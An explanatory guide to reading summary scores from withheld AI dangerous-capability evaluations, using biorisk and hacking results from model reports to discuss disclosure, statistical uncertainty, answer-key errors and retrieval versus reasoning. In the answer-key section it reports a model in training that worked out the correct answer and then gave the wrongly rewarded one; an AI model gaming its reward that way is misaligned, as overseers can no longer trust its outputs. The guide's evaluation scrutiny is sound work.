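# Interpreting non-public AI capability evaluations from summary results

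## What is a non-public evaluation, and why is it withheld?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The evaluator may be the model's developer, a government institute or a specialist firm. It gives the model a set of questions or tasks, called items, compares the responses with an answer key or marking guide, and adds up the marks. A benchmark is a test that lets people compare models on the same basis. Developers publish scores in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which describes the tests on a new model and gives the results as support for conclusions about its risks and safeguards.

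A non-public evaluation is a capability test whose owner publishes few or none of the items. Outsiders get a summary result, which is a total score or a verdict with a short description, but not the answers or the marks on each item. The practice is most common in tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology.

OpenAI's October 2026 release of GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, shows how a developer gets from a score to a decision. OpenAI gave the model four tests that bear on biological risk. One was a set of questions on biorisk knowledge, prepared with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The model attempted each question 32 times, and OpenAI marked its most frequent answer. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model scored 78.3%. It also refused 9.4% of the questions.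 Because a refusal can hide knowledge, OpenAI computed a second score that counts refusals as correct. That score was 85.0%, above the indicative threshold of 80% for what the company calls High capability. With this adjustment, the model passed the threshold on three of the four tests. OpenAI kept the High classification and supplies the model only to organisations it approves.

Only some of the tests in a model report are used to determine the model's risk level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, lists the evaluations behind its High and Critical biological assessments separately from "additional informational assessments".

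Some further vocabulary comes up constantly. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to bring out a model's best performance: prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget. Retrieval means answering by producing a fact that the model remembers or looks up, as opposed to working the answer out. An autograder is an AI model that marks another model's answers. A human baseline is the score of a described group of people on the same test. A rule-out threshold is a score below which the evaluator concludes that a capability of concern is absent. (OpenAI's 80% works in the other direction, as a sign that the capability may be present.)

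Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A held-out test is one that its owner keeps from developers so that models cannot be trained on it. An attestation is a public statement in which an independent party confirms that it has seen the withheld details and reports what it found. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes STREAM, a standard that lists what a model report should include about each chemical or biological benchmark.

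It is easy to run "non-public" and "held-out" together. A developer's in-house test is non-public, but the developer knows every item in it.

### Degrees of disclosure

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) sorts test sets by who can obtain the data: public sets, public sets without the answers, private sets open to researchers, and closed sets. For people reading a model report, it is more useful to sort them by what information they get.

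| Degree | What the reader holds | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully public | Every item and answer, the method, the score | Inspect the items and rerun the test |
| Semi-private | The score, a description, perhaps the names of the parties with access | Ask who has seen the items and what interest they have in the result |
| Described with a sample item | The score, a description, one or more items, possibly redacted | Judge the kind of task and its difficulty, if the sample is typical |
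| Described only in words | The score, the topic, perhaps the number of items | Judge relevance roughly and guess at difficulty |
| Named only | A statement that testing took place | Record that the developer claims to have tested |

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which tests knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber misuse, is fully public. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists it among the benchmarks in common use. McCaslin and colleagues quote an observation that scores on its biology questions levelled off well below 100%, which suggests errors in the benchmark's own data. Because the benchmark is public, anyone who suspects such an error can check the questions and answer key.

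The owner of a semi-private test shows its items to a few parties, and readers need to know which ones. The standard cautionary example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) recounts that Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark only after OpenAI had announced its own result on it. Readers of the announcement saw a score on an apparently hidden test without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the questions.

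Model reports rarely include sample items. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time, and found no example question in any of them. Developers can publish redacted examples, however. McCaslin and colleagues point to a 2024 OpenAI publication that did so, and they also wrote their own specimen with invented content, blacking out the organism and the procedure. A reader can still see that the task calls for a multi-part laboratory protocol, that the sample answer is roughly a thousand words long, and that the item is of about average difficulty for the test.

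OpenAI's Bio-Probe is an example of an evaluation described in words. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes a fairly informative passage from the company's report. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model receives the context of an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Readers of the passage can only guess how surprising the results are, and therefore how hard the test is. Other descriptions give less detail, such as the Claude Opus 4 report's description of a 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge.

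Meta's report on Llama 4 is at the bottom of the scale. It mentions expert-designed evaluations of whether the model could help malicious actors plan or carry out attacks with such weapons, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found no account of the method or scope, which leaves readers no basis for assessing the evaluations.

### The reasons for withholding, and how far each one goes

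Outsiders most readily accept hazardous content as a reason for withholding an evaluation. A question about an obscure step towards a weapon may teach that step to whoever reads it, which is an information hazard. Publicity about a possible misuse may also give someone the idea, which is an attention hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* bases a three-tier scheme on these two hazards. Under this scheme, private datasets stay with the developer, the evaluator and national security bodies that need them for a decision. In-depth methods go to trusted networks of experts and agencies. The public should get the research question, the general method, how the evaluator calculated the results, the headline scores, the limitations, and one example question with the dangerous parts removed.

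That is much more than many model reports contain, and it comes from the industry. The hazard argument is strong for test items that contain dangerous text but doesn't apply to harmless items in the same test. Its strength also depends on the result. The same brief notes that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability, partly because such a finding gives a malicious reader less to exploit. The case for withholding details is stronger if a model has crossed a threshold.

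Contamination can affect harmless items as well. A model trained on a test may recall the answers, and its score then overstates what it can do. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) cites research in which the inflation grew with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) mentions documented cases in GPT-4 and Llama 2.

Test items kept off the web can still end up in the training data. An outside evaluator who tests a commercial model through the developer's API, the interface other software uses to query the model, reveals every prompt to the developer in plain text. Contracts and no-logging arrangements reduce the risk that the developer will train on those prompts, but *Double Blind Evals* points out that they rely on trust. With an in-house test, the developer has the items from the start, so withholding them from the public does little more than protect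 against accidental scraping.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing test items can also help address contamination, because developers can more easily filter the items out of their training data and outsiders can check published responses to each item for traces of memorisation. This works when developers are honest and have good filters, but it does not stop a developer from deliberately training on the test, and an evaluator who publishes everything cannot take it back. Publishing a single item carries much less risk. On a hypothetical test of 50 items, one published item can shift the score by at most two percentage points, and the evaluator can exclude it from the score. Reed and colleagues likewise think that publishing one example preserves many of the benefits of keeping a test private.

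Gaming means deliberately raising or lowering a score. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) lists inserting test items into training data on purpose and collusion between test makers and model developers. Withholding the items from the developer as well as the public prevents the first. It does not prevent collusion and may make it easier to hide, because the curator of a private benchmark alone controls access, updates and scoring.

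The incentives also differ in tests of dangerous capabilities. A high score in mathematics helps a developer impress customers, but a high score on a biorisk test can bring restrictions and delay, so the temptation is to score low. Contamination raises scores, so on these tests it makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that runs its own test can get a low score by making a poor effort at elicitation, whether or not the public can see the items. Preventing gaming is therefore a good reason for an outside evaluator to withhold a test from developers, but a weak reason for a developer to withhold its own test from the public.

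The cost of writing new items makes both problems worse. Hard items take specialists to write, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that much of the useful information in an ageing benchmark comes from the few items that are still difficult and uncontaminated. Publishing those items would waste the most expensive part of the test. Bio-Probe depends on results that seven academics have not yet made public, and the supply of such material is limited. This reason for withholding a test weakens once it saturates, meaning that models score close to the top of the scale, because the owner then loses little by releasing it unless the items are hazardous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight AI labs, found that the publicly described benchmarks in recent model reports had all saturated rapidly.

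The most obvious reason to withhold an evaluation is its commercial value. Outside organisations such as SecureBio, Gryphon Scientific and Deloitte have supplied tests that appear in model reports, and a test that anyone can download is harder to sell. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that proprietary benchmarks need not be public. However, commercial value does not justify refusing access to a regulator or an independent reviewer, because a confidentiality agreement would protect the owner's income just as well.

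### Hiding the items and hiding the facts about the test

Any of the five reasons can justify withholding a test's items, but none seems to justify withholding the number of items. An attacker can't use that number, a model can't learn answers from it, and no one can resell it as a test. The same is largely true of the format. Disclosing that a test is multiple choice, or that it asks for a written protocol, gives a developer or a criminal nothing useful, though an unusually specific description of the output might need trimming.

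Some details of grading should be withheld, while others can be disclosed. An answer key contains the answers, and a marking guide for a particular question often does too, so both need the same protection as the test items. An evaluator can safely disclose who marked the responses, how many graders looked at each one and how often they agreed. An outside evaluator may have reason to withhold the exact instructions to its autograder, because a developer could train a model to produce responses that the autograder scores highly. The evaluator can still disclose that it used an autograder and how closely the marks matched those of human experts.

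The drafting of STREAM offers some evidence for this division. McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts, evaluators and people familiar with testing at the large AI companies, and changed or dropped criteria that these reviewers flagged as sensitive. They kept the criteria on the number of items, the answer format and the grading process.

Some test methods are sensitive because the technique itself is hazardous, as with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that reusable templates and procedures for transforming prompts can make misuse easier. It proposes publishing totals and giving affected organisations and authorised reviewers controlled access to the details. Frontier Model Forum places the details of elicitation techniques, which enhance a model, in the tier for trusted recipients, but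 acknowledges that many experts would publish them and that there was no consensus.

### Who relies on the summaries

Governments use published results to decide how much caution a model warrants and how soon to prepare for the next one. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and developers' voluntary commitments to the White House both include dangerous capability tests. McCaslin and colleagues stress that poor evidence can lead to too much caution as well as too little. They consider open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, especially critical because a release is often irreversible.

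Researchers and other close readers want to know whether a developer's conclusion follows from its tests. Epoch AI began its review with Anthropic's statement that it could not clearly rule out a certain level of risk, and asked how the company had reached that conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says developers usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, should indicate safety. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision that its newest model had not reached the next biology threshold, but could not tell what higher number would have changed that decision.

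Journalists usually have to decide within hours whether a score is news, with no way to check it. Infobae reports that on the day of the GPT-Rosalind-6 release, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World Class Bio, a test that SecureBio had run, from 61.6% to 59.2%. The first figure came from a run with web search, which the comparison models did not have, and a reporter could not have known this from the score alone.

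iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing. It describes an alternative from Gray Swan, a safety start-up that runs its own tests and publishes scores for each model. But Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also keeps its test items private, "so they stay out of training data", and customers who want independent evidence when choosing a model to buy or host are still reading summary results.

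## What does one score on a hidden test establish?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Deloitte staff with experience in biosecurity wrote the questions, and outside experts marked the models' answers by hand, using a separate marking guide for each question. Anthropic also had results from the summer of 2024 for novices with science or engineering degrees, people with degrees in the field, and experts with doctorates in it. It wanted to see how the models' knowledge of specific steps towards a weapon compared with that of each group, and how it changed between model versions.

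The threshold was 27 of 33 questions. Anthropic would count it as reached if a model, standing in for a novice with AI help, matched or beat the experts on more than 80% of the questions. Both new models beat the experts on 17, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the later version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 had each done so on 18. Anthropic judged 17 to be "well below the threshold of concern", but warned of "low scoring reliability" because people had marked the answers. The threshold was the same for Claude Sonnet 3.7. In a comment on the forum post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a reader quotes 27 of 33 from that model's card.

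The score of 17 out of 33 is the number of comparisons with experts that Opus 4 won, not a mark of 52%. A model exactly as good as the experts overall, but stronger on some questions and weaker on others, would win about half the comparisons, which is roughly what Opus 4 did. A result "well below the threshold" is therefore compatible with knowledge at the level of a specialist with a doctorate. Much depends on how Anthropic combined the marks of several experts into one "expert performance" per question, which the description doesn't specify. Winning 17 comparisons is a stronger result if Anthropic used the best expert's mark than if it used the average. Matching the experts also counts toward the threshold, while the reported score, going by its wording, includes only wins, so the number to compare with 27 could be higher than 17.

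Reed and colleagues use this test to illustrate the limits of short descriptions. They could not tell from its description whether the questions ask for facts or for reasoning and planning, whether the instructions are open-ended or precise with clear criteria for success, or whether a good answer is a broad summary or a detailed technical one.

Other parts of the card narrow this down a little. Anthropic lists "open-ended questions" about steps of bioweapons pathways among its types of biological test. That fits the 33 questions and the hand marking, so the test is probably not multiple choice. The clues conflict on whether it tests facts or reasoning. Its name suggests facts, but in the same chapter Anthropic writes that its evaluations are "not attempts to elicit single pieces of information", and a quiz on isolated facts would be such an attempt. One sample question with the dangerous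 words blacked out would probably show which it tests.

Anthropic later stopped reporting on the test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, has six sections of biological results and none for the 33 questions. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, from November, still lists the test in its table of evaluations but gives no result. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, no longer lists it. That card says Anthropic left out evaluations that had saturated during the testing of Opus 4.5, but doesn't name them. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports three older automated tests of help with known biological weapons, but not the hand-marked questions.

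If the 33 questions were among the saturated tests, Claude's score rose from 17 wins in May 2025 to a level too high to be useful by November, and Anthropic didn't publish the later score. That explanation doesn't quite fit the dates, because Anthropic had already stopped reporting the results in September, before the Opus 4.5 card. Anthropic may instead have dropped the test because it distrusted the marking, or it may have withheld the result. It said in the Opus 4 card that it keeps some thresholds and results private because they are sensitive. A reader in 2026 who wants to know how well current Claude models do on these 33 questions has only the May 2025 result.

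### What a split by difficulty adds

The Opus 4 card is more informative about hacking. Anthropic gave the model capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or website. Some came from the public benchmark Cybench and others from Anthropic and its partners. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 solved 12 of 15 web application challenges and breaks the total down by difficulty: 11 of 11 easy, 1 of 2 medium and 0 of 2 hard. It defines an easy challenge as one that should take a person less than an hour and a half, a medium one as taking up to four hours and a hard one as taking much longer, although it calls these times very rough.

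A score of 12 out of 15 could come from eight combinations of easy, medium and hard challenges, ranging from 8 easy ones plus all four of the others to 11 easy ones plus one medium or hard. These combinations would call for different responses, but without the split by difficulty, the score would look like mastery of the subject. A model that solves both hard challenges can do work that takes a specialist more than half a day, and Opus 4 showed no sign of that ability on web applications.

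The split also changes how the web score compares with the others.

| Opus 4, type of challenge | Total | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 12/15 | 11/11 | 1/2 | 0/2 |
| Cryptography | 8/22 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 2/9 |
| Exploiting programs on a server | 5/9 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 0/2 |
| Reverse engineering | 4/8 | 3/5 | 0/2 | 1/1 |
| Networks | 2/4 | 1/1 | 1/3 | none |

About 35 of the 44 points between Opus 4's scores on web challenges (80%) and cryptography (36%) come from the different mix of difficulty levels. Nearly three quarters of the web challenges are easy, against a third of the cryptography ones. If Opus 4 had kept its web success rates on the cryptography mix, it would have solved all 7 easy challenges, half of the 6 medium ones and none of the 9 hard ones, for a total of 10 out of 22, or 45%. The two hard cryptography challenges it solved are arguably the most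 worrying results in the table, yet cryptography has the lowest total of any category.

A score of 0 out of 2 on hard web challenges is compatible with a true success rate of well over half, because two challenges are too few for a reliable estimate. Adding the five categories together gives firmer figures: 23 of 29 easy challenges, 5 of 15 medium and 3 of 14 hard. These totals show a clear decline with difficulty, although they hide differences between the categories.

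Burnell and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that a single aggregate figure hides where a system succeeds and where it fails, and that researchers should report performance by the features of a problem that matter. Anthropic knew how novices, intermediates and experts had done on the 33 bioweapons questions, so it could have sorted the questions by difficulty into those that novices answer well, those that take a degree and those that only specialists manage. Publishing the fraction answered correctly in each group would not have disclosed a topic, an organism or a method.

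### How far chance can move a score

Each of the 33 questions is worth three percentage points. The drop from 18 to 17 between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 is the smallest change the test can register.

A hypothetical model answers 20 of 33 questions correctly, or 61%. If the 33 are a random sample from a large pool of similar questions, the model's success rate on the whole pool may be higher or lower, because the sample may happen to be easier or harder for it than the pool. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put limits on a proportion, contains every pool rate at which the observed score would be unsurprising.

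With a pool rate of p and n questions, scores scatter around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% interval contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 0.606. The lower limit is p = 0.437, where the standard error is 0.086 and 1.96 times that is 0.169, the distance to 0.606. The upper limit is p = 0.753, where the standard error is 0.075 and 1.96 times that is 0.147, again the distance to 0.606. The interval therefore runs from about 44%, which would mean the model fails more often than it succeeds, to about 75%, or three correct answers in four.

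The width of the uncertainty interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Halving the width therefore takes about four times as many questions, or 132, and specialists have to write and mark them all.

The same calculation for Opus 4's 17 wins gives an interval of about 35% to 68%, well below Anthropic's threshold of 27 wins, or 82%. A model that would beat or match the experts on 80% of the pool would score 17 or lower less than once in 4,000 tests of this length. Bad luck in the choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the result, which supports Anthropic's conclusion on this point. A score closer to the threshold would be harder to interpret. A model with a true rate of 85%, which is above the threshold, would still score below 27 about one time in five.

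### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose a second invented model scores 26 on the same 33 questions, six more than the first. Its interval is about 62% to 89%, which overlaps with the first model's 44% to 75%. This overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, though people often read it that way. Separate intervals treat the models as if each had answered its own random set of questions. Because both answered the same ones, a fair comparison goes question by question.

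The usual tool is the exact form of McNemar's test. It uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models solved, since questions that both solved or both missed cannot separate them. If the models were equally good at this kind of question, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction.

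From totals of 20 and 26, a reader knows that the stronger model won six more of the disagreements than the weaker one. The number of disagreements could be anything from 6 to 20. These are some of the possibilities, all on the same invented scores:

| Only the stronger model solved | Only the weaker model solved | Both solved | Neither solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 20 | 7 | 0.03 |
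| 7 | 1 | 19 | 6 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 18 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 13 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 0.26 |

In the top row, the stronger model solved every question the weaker one did, plus six more. That would be evidence of a real difference by the common convention that a p-value under 0.05 is significant. None of the other seven possible divisions meets that convention. In the bottom row, the two models have quite different strengths, and a lead that large would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

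Some rows are more likely than others. If one model's success on a question were independent of the other's, there would be about 10 disagreements in one direction and 4 in the other. Models usually fail many of the same hard questions, which suggests a row nearer the top, but a reader cannot work out how near from the totals.

The evaluator, by contrast, can look this up, because it has each model's marks on all 33 questions. It could publish those marks without revealing the questions. A row of ones and zeros for each model, with the questions identified only by number, would let anyone run the test above. It would also show whether a later model that gained two points had simply solved two more questions, or had solved nine new ones and failed seven that the earlier model solved. Burnell and colleagues asked for results on every item as well as breakdowns. The hazard argument for hiding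 questions hardly applies to the marks alone, though an evaluator might shuffle the numbering if the questions followed the order of steps in a weapons process.

Even a split by difficulty can narrow down how many challenges only one of two models solved. On the web challenges in the Opus 4 card, Claude Opus 4 solved 12 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 11. Based on the totals alone, the models could have differed on anywhere from one to seven challenges. But Anthropic also gives Sonnet 4's split: 10 of 11 easy challenges, 1 of 2 medium and 0 of 2 hard. Opus 4 therefore solved one easy challenge that Sonnet 4 missed, and neither solved a hard one. The models differed on one challenge if they solved the same medium one, and on three if they didn't. Neither result is evidence that Opus 4 is better at these challenges.

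### What the intervals assume and leave out

All of these calculations treat the questions as a random sample from a larger pool. Deloitte's staff did not choose theirs at random, and presumably wrote about the steps they considered important. If the 33 questions cover everything Anthropic cares about, there is no larger pool, and 17 is simply the result. If the writers favoured topics on which they could find material, or topics that older models had failed, the score may be biased in a way that no interval reflects. Readers could look at the questions and judge what pool they represent if the test were public, but because it is hidden they have to rely on the evaluator's description.

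The Wilson interval also assumes that the results on different questions are independent. Models tend to get questions about the same procedure or organism right or wrong together. Suppose the 33 invented questions come in 11 groups of three, with a correlation of 0.5 between the results within a group. They then carry only as much information as about 16 independent questions, and the interval around the score of 20 widens from 44–75% to about 37–80%. A reader who is given only the number of questions can't tell whether the interval should be wider.

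Models' answers also vary from one attempt to the next. On another private test, SecureBio's questions on creative biology, Anthropic sampled several answers to each question and found high variance between them. It reports Opus 4's mean score as 0.45 ± 0.08 without defining the ± 0.08. The 95% interval is about 0.29 to 0.61 if that figure is a standard error, or 0.37 to 0.53 if it already marks a 95% interval. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.41 ± 0.1, so Anthropic's conclusion that the two models are broadly comparable is sound either way. Such labels were rare at the time. Reed and colleagues found that, on a virology test used by all three developers in their review, Google DeepMind labelled its confidence intervals, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave none.

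Anthropic's reporting has improved in places. For Claude Opus 5, it used an unpublished task from the company Dyno Therapeutics, in which a model studies measurements of RNA sequences and predicts how other sequences will perform. Anthropic ran each model eight times and plotted the runs individually, leaving out those that fell below the human median. Only one of Opus 5's eight runs beat the best human participant at predicting the top sequences. Had Anthropic run the task once and gotten that result, it could have reported that the model outperformed every human tested.

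Marking errors are a further source of uncertainty, and the one that Anthropic raised about the 33 questions. If the markers got, say, 10% of the comparisons with the experts wrong at random, about three of the 33 verdicts would be wrong. Another round of marking could then easily shift the total by one or two, which would make the step from 18 to 17 meaningless. But errors at that rate would be far too few to make a dangerous model look safe. For a model that deserved 27 to score 17 on average, the markers would have to be wrong nearly half of the time. Consistently harsh marking is a more serious possibility, because its errors would not cancel out, but it would still have had to turn ten wins or ties into losses to lower a score from 27 to 17.

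A 95% confidence interval on a score accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, not for lucky guesses, weak prompting or answers the model had memorised.

### Errors in the answer key

The answer key may contain errors, although the discussion so far has assumed it is correct. In June 2026, Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Specialists wrote these problems, and a mathematical answer is normally either right or wrong, so answer keys for open-ended biology questions are unlikely to be more accurate.

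The effect on a score depends on the kind of error. A slip in the wording that misleads nobody doesn't affect the score, but a wrong answer in the key causes correct solutions to be marked wrong, which lowers the highest possible score. If all the errors had been of this second kind, a perfect model would have scored 58%. Assuming that the faulty problems were no easier or harder than the rest, a model that could solve half of the problems would have scored about 29%, and a true gap of 20 points between two models would have appeared as about 12. Some of the 42% were probably less damaging, so these figures are best read as the worst case for errors that reject correct answers. Faulty problems can also raise scores, for instance when a mistake in the wording makes a problem easier than intended. Either way, scores on the old and new sets are results on different tests.

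If a developer trains a model on a test with an error in its answer key, the model can earn a mark for an answer that its own working contradicts, which can make the key look correct. While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic came across a geometry problem with a wrong stored answer. The correct area was 24, but the training process rewarded 48. The model worked out 24 several times and then gave 48 as its final answer.

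Outsiders can look for faults like these in a public test such as WMDP, but only the owner of a hidden test and the people it gives access to can check the answer key against the facts. The best questions to check first are those on which several strong models give the same "wrong" answer. Finding them requires the models' responses as well as their marks.

Outsiders can catch some errors in published figures. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reports scores of 0.845 and 0.912 on two private virology tasks, "exceeding the previous scores of 0.89 and 0.88". The first score is lower than its predecessor, so either a number or the claim is wrong. Readers could spot this because the card gives the old and new scores together. In the same card, Anthropic replaced a chart of results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, because it had shown scores on the public test set. Anthropic also corrected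 its account of the training data, which had included a reshuffled mix of the public training and test puzzles. Catching that error required knowing what the model had been trained on.

A faulty answer key is a particular problem for a test meant to rule out a capability, because it makes the reassuring result more likely. If 42% of the questions in a 33-question test were faulty and each fault lost the model a mark, the highest possible score would be 19, so even a model that knew everything on the subject could not reach 27. Anthropic's test has some protection against this, since experts marked with the same faulty key lose marks too. Still, the four Claude models scored 18, 18, 17 and 17. A ceiling just above that level would produce such a pattern, and so would unreliable marking or a real lack of progress. Anthropic or Deloitte could look for the cause by reviewing the 16 questions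 on which Opus 4 did not beat the experts.

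## Did the test require retrieving facts or reasoning?

Even with a flawless answer key, the meaning of 17 wins out of 33 would depend on whether Anthropic's bioweapons questions require facts or plans.

A solver can answer a pure retrieval item by looking up a fact, such as the boiling point of ethanol. A pure reasoning item supplies every fact the solver needs, such as three people's diaries and a train timetable for working out when they can meet. Most items in a science test fall between the two. Working out why a baker's loaf collapsed takes some knowledge of yeast and some inference from the baker's notes. Other items can be solved either way. A solver can remember that water boils at about 70°C on the summit of Everest or calculate it from the air pressure, and the final answer isn't enough to tell which method the solver used.

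### Why the difference matters

A misuse test is meant to measure what the model adds to what a person could already do with a search engine and a library. A model that recalls a published fact may save that person a few minutes. But no web page contains a plan fitted to their equipment or an explanation of why their experiment failed, so without the model they would need an experienced colleague. Legitimate users benefit in the same way, since a biologist can usually find a reference value but may lose weeks to a procedure that fails for no obvious reason.

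Retrieval can still pose a risk, however. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on more than 1,900 tasks modelled on everyday biology research. Finding records in specialised databases was among the hardest tasks, even for models with web search. A model that could do this reliably would give its user real help without much reasoning. Conversely, some reasoning tests, such as school arithmetic, measure skills that few people need help with.

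### Why a total cannot be split

Let A be the total score, s the share of items that need reasoning, r the model's accuracy on those items and f its accuracy on the factual ones. Then

A = s·r + (1 − s)·f, which gives r = (A − (1 − s)·f)/s.

A reader who has only the total doesn't know f, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting f to 1 gives the lowest possible r, and setting it to 0 gives the highest:

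max(0, (A − (1 − s))/s) ≤ r ≤ min(1, A/s).

The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published this method of bounds in 1953 to work out what one can infer about the groups living in a district from the district's totals.

A hypothetical test has 60 factual items and 40 that need reasoning. A model that scores 70 out of 100 could have got all the factual items right but only 10 of the reasoning items (25%), or all the reasoning items and half of the factual ones, or anything in between. The table gives the range of possible reasoning scores for three hypothetical totals.

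| Share of items that need reasoning | Total 20% | Total 70% | Total 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0–100% | 0–100% | 50–100% |
| 40% | 0–50% | 25–100% | 75–100% |
| 60% | 0–33% | 50–100% | 83–100% |
| 80% | 0–25% | 63–88% | 88–100% |
| Unknown | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |

A high total is informative if the reader knows s, but most summaries don't report it. The left-hand column matters for tests meant to rule out a capability. If only a fifth of the items need reasoning, a model can solve all of them and still score only 20% overall. The bounds also apply to Claude Opus 4's 17 wins on 33 questions. If 16 of the questions needed reasoning, those wins could include all 16 or none of them.

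Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If the reader has good reason to think the model correctly answers at least 90% of comparable factual questions, then with a total of 70% and s at 40%, its reasoning score is between 25% and 40%. The extremes in the table are unlikely for most models, and a model with broad knowledge probably has a reasoning score nearer the lower end.

Models differ in how much they know and how well they reason. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, ran 15 language models on 16,108 items from 20 public benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model from Meta, answered 68.3% correctly. A model about a thirtieth of its size, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, answered 69.8% correctly. Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size, while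 models that write out their reasoning before answering did better at logic and quantitative problems. Two models can therefore get nearly the same total score even though one knows more and the other reasons better.

### How contamination and search change an item

The share s depends on the model as well as the items. A model that has read a puzzle together with its solution can repeat the solution, so the puzzle is a retrieval item for that model. If 10 of the 40 reasoning items in the invented test had leaked into the training data, only 30 would still measure reasoning. A model could then score 70% while failing all 30.

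A close variant with a worked solution can have much the same effect, because the model only has to swap in the new numbers. Keeping a test private makes leaks less likely, but it doesn't turn a factual question into a reasoning question. A new, private question about a published melting point still tests memory. OpenAI's Bio-Probe, with its unpublished results, largely avoids this problem.

When a model has web access during a test, a factual question measures whether it can find the right page and recognise the answer, rather than whether it remembers the answer. If the question itself is online, the model may also find the answer key. In tests by Laurent and colleagues, web search and code execution clearly improved scores on questions about the text of papers, patents and clinical trials. Scores stayed low on questions about figures, supplementary files and databases, where a model may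 reach the right document and still fail to extract the information.

When a developer reports scores with and without search, readers can estimate how much of the test depends on looking things up. McCaslin and colleagues include results under alternative conditions in their checklist for model reports. A large gap means many items depend on facts the model lacks but can find. A small gap is ambiguous, because the model may already know the facts or the items may not depend on them. In OpenAI's published results, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4 points higher on World Class Bio with web search than without it, which fits either explanation and may also be chance.

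### Changing familiar problems

An evaluator can look for recall more directly by changing a well-known problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. In one such problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. If the total is changed to $1.30, the ball costs 15 cents, and a model that still answers 5 cents is probably repeating what it has read. If a model solved 80% of the original problems and 60% of the altered ones, recall or some other shortcut would account for about 20 points of its score, provided the changes didn't make the problems harder.

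SVAMP, a 2021 benchmark, applied this idea to elementary arithmetic problems. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) discuss it in the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper. SVAMP showed that earlier scores had overstated what systems could do, because the systems relied on familiar templates. Researchers later cited high SVAMP scores as evidence that models can reason, although most of its items require very little reasoning. Passing an altered test is good evidence against memorisation, but it is evidence of reasoning only at the level those items require.

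Laurent and colleagues tested models on 101 questions about figures in scientific papers and 100 about tables, posing each question in three ways. The model received an image of the figure or table, the whole paper, or only the question, in which case it also had to find the paper. Question writers were told to make sure that only the figure or table contained the answer. Scores fell from the first version to the second, and again from the second to the third. All the models were good at reading figures and especially tables when given them directly, but much weaker when they had to find them first.

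Because the question stays the same, the fall in scores measures the difficulty of finding the source, not of interpreting it. The headline comparison in *LABBench2* doesn't isolate that difficulty. Scores were 26 to 46 points lower than on the earlier version of the benchmark, but that drop combines the effects of new questions, a switch away from multiple choice and more searching.

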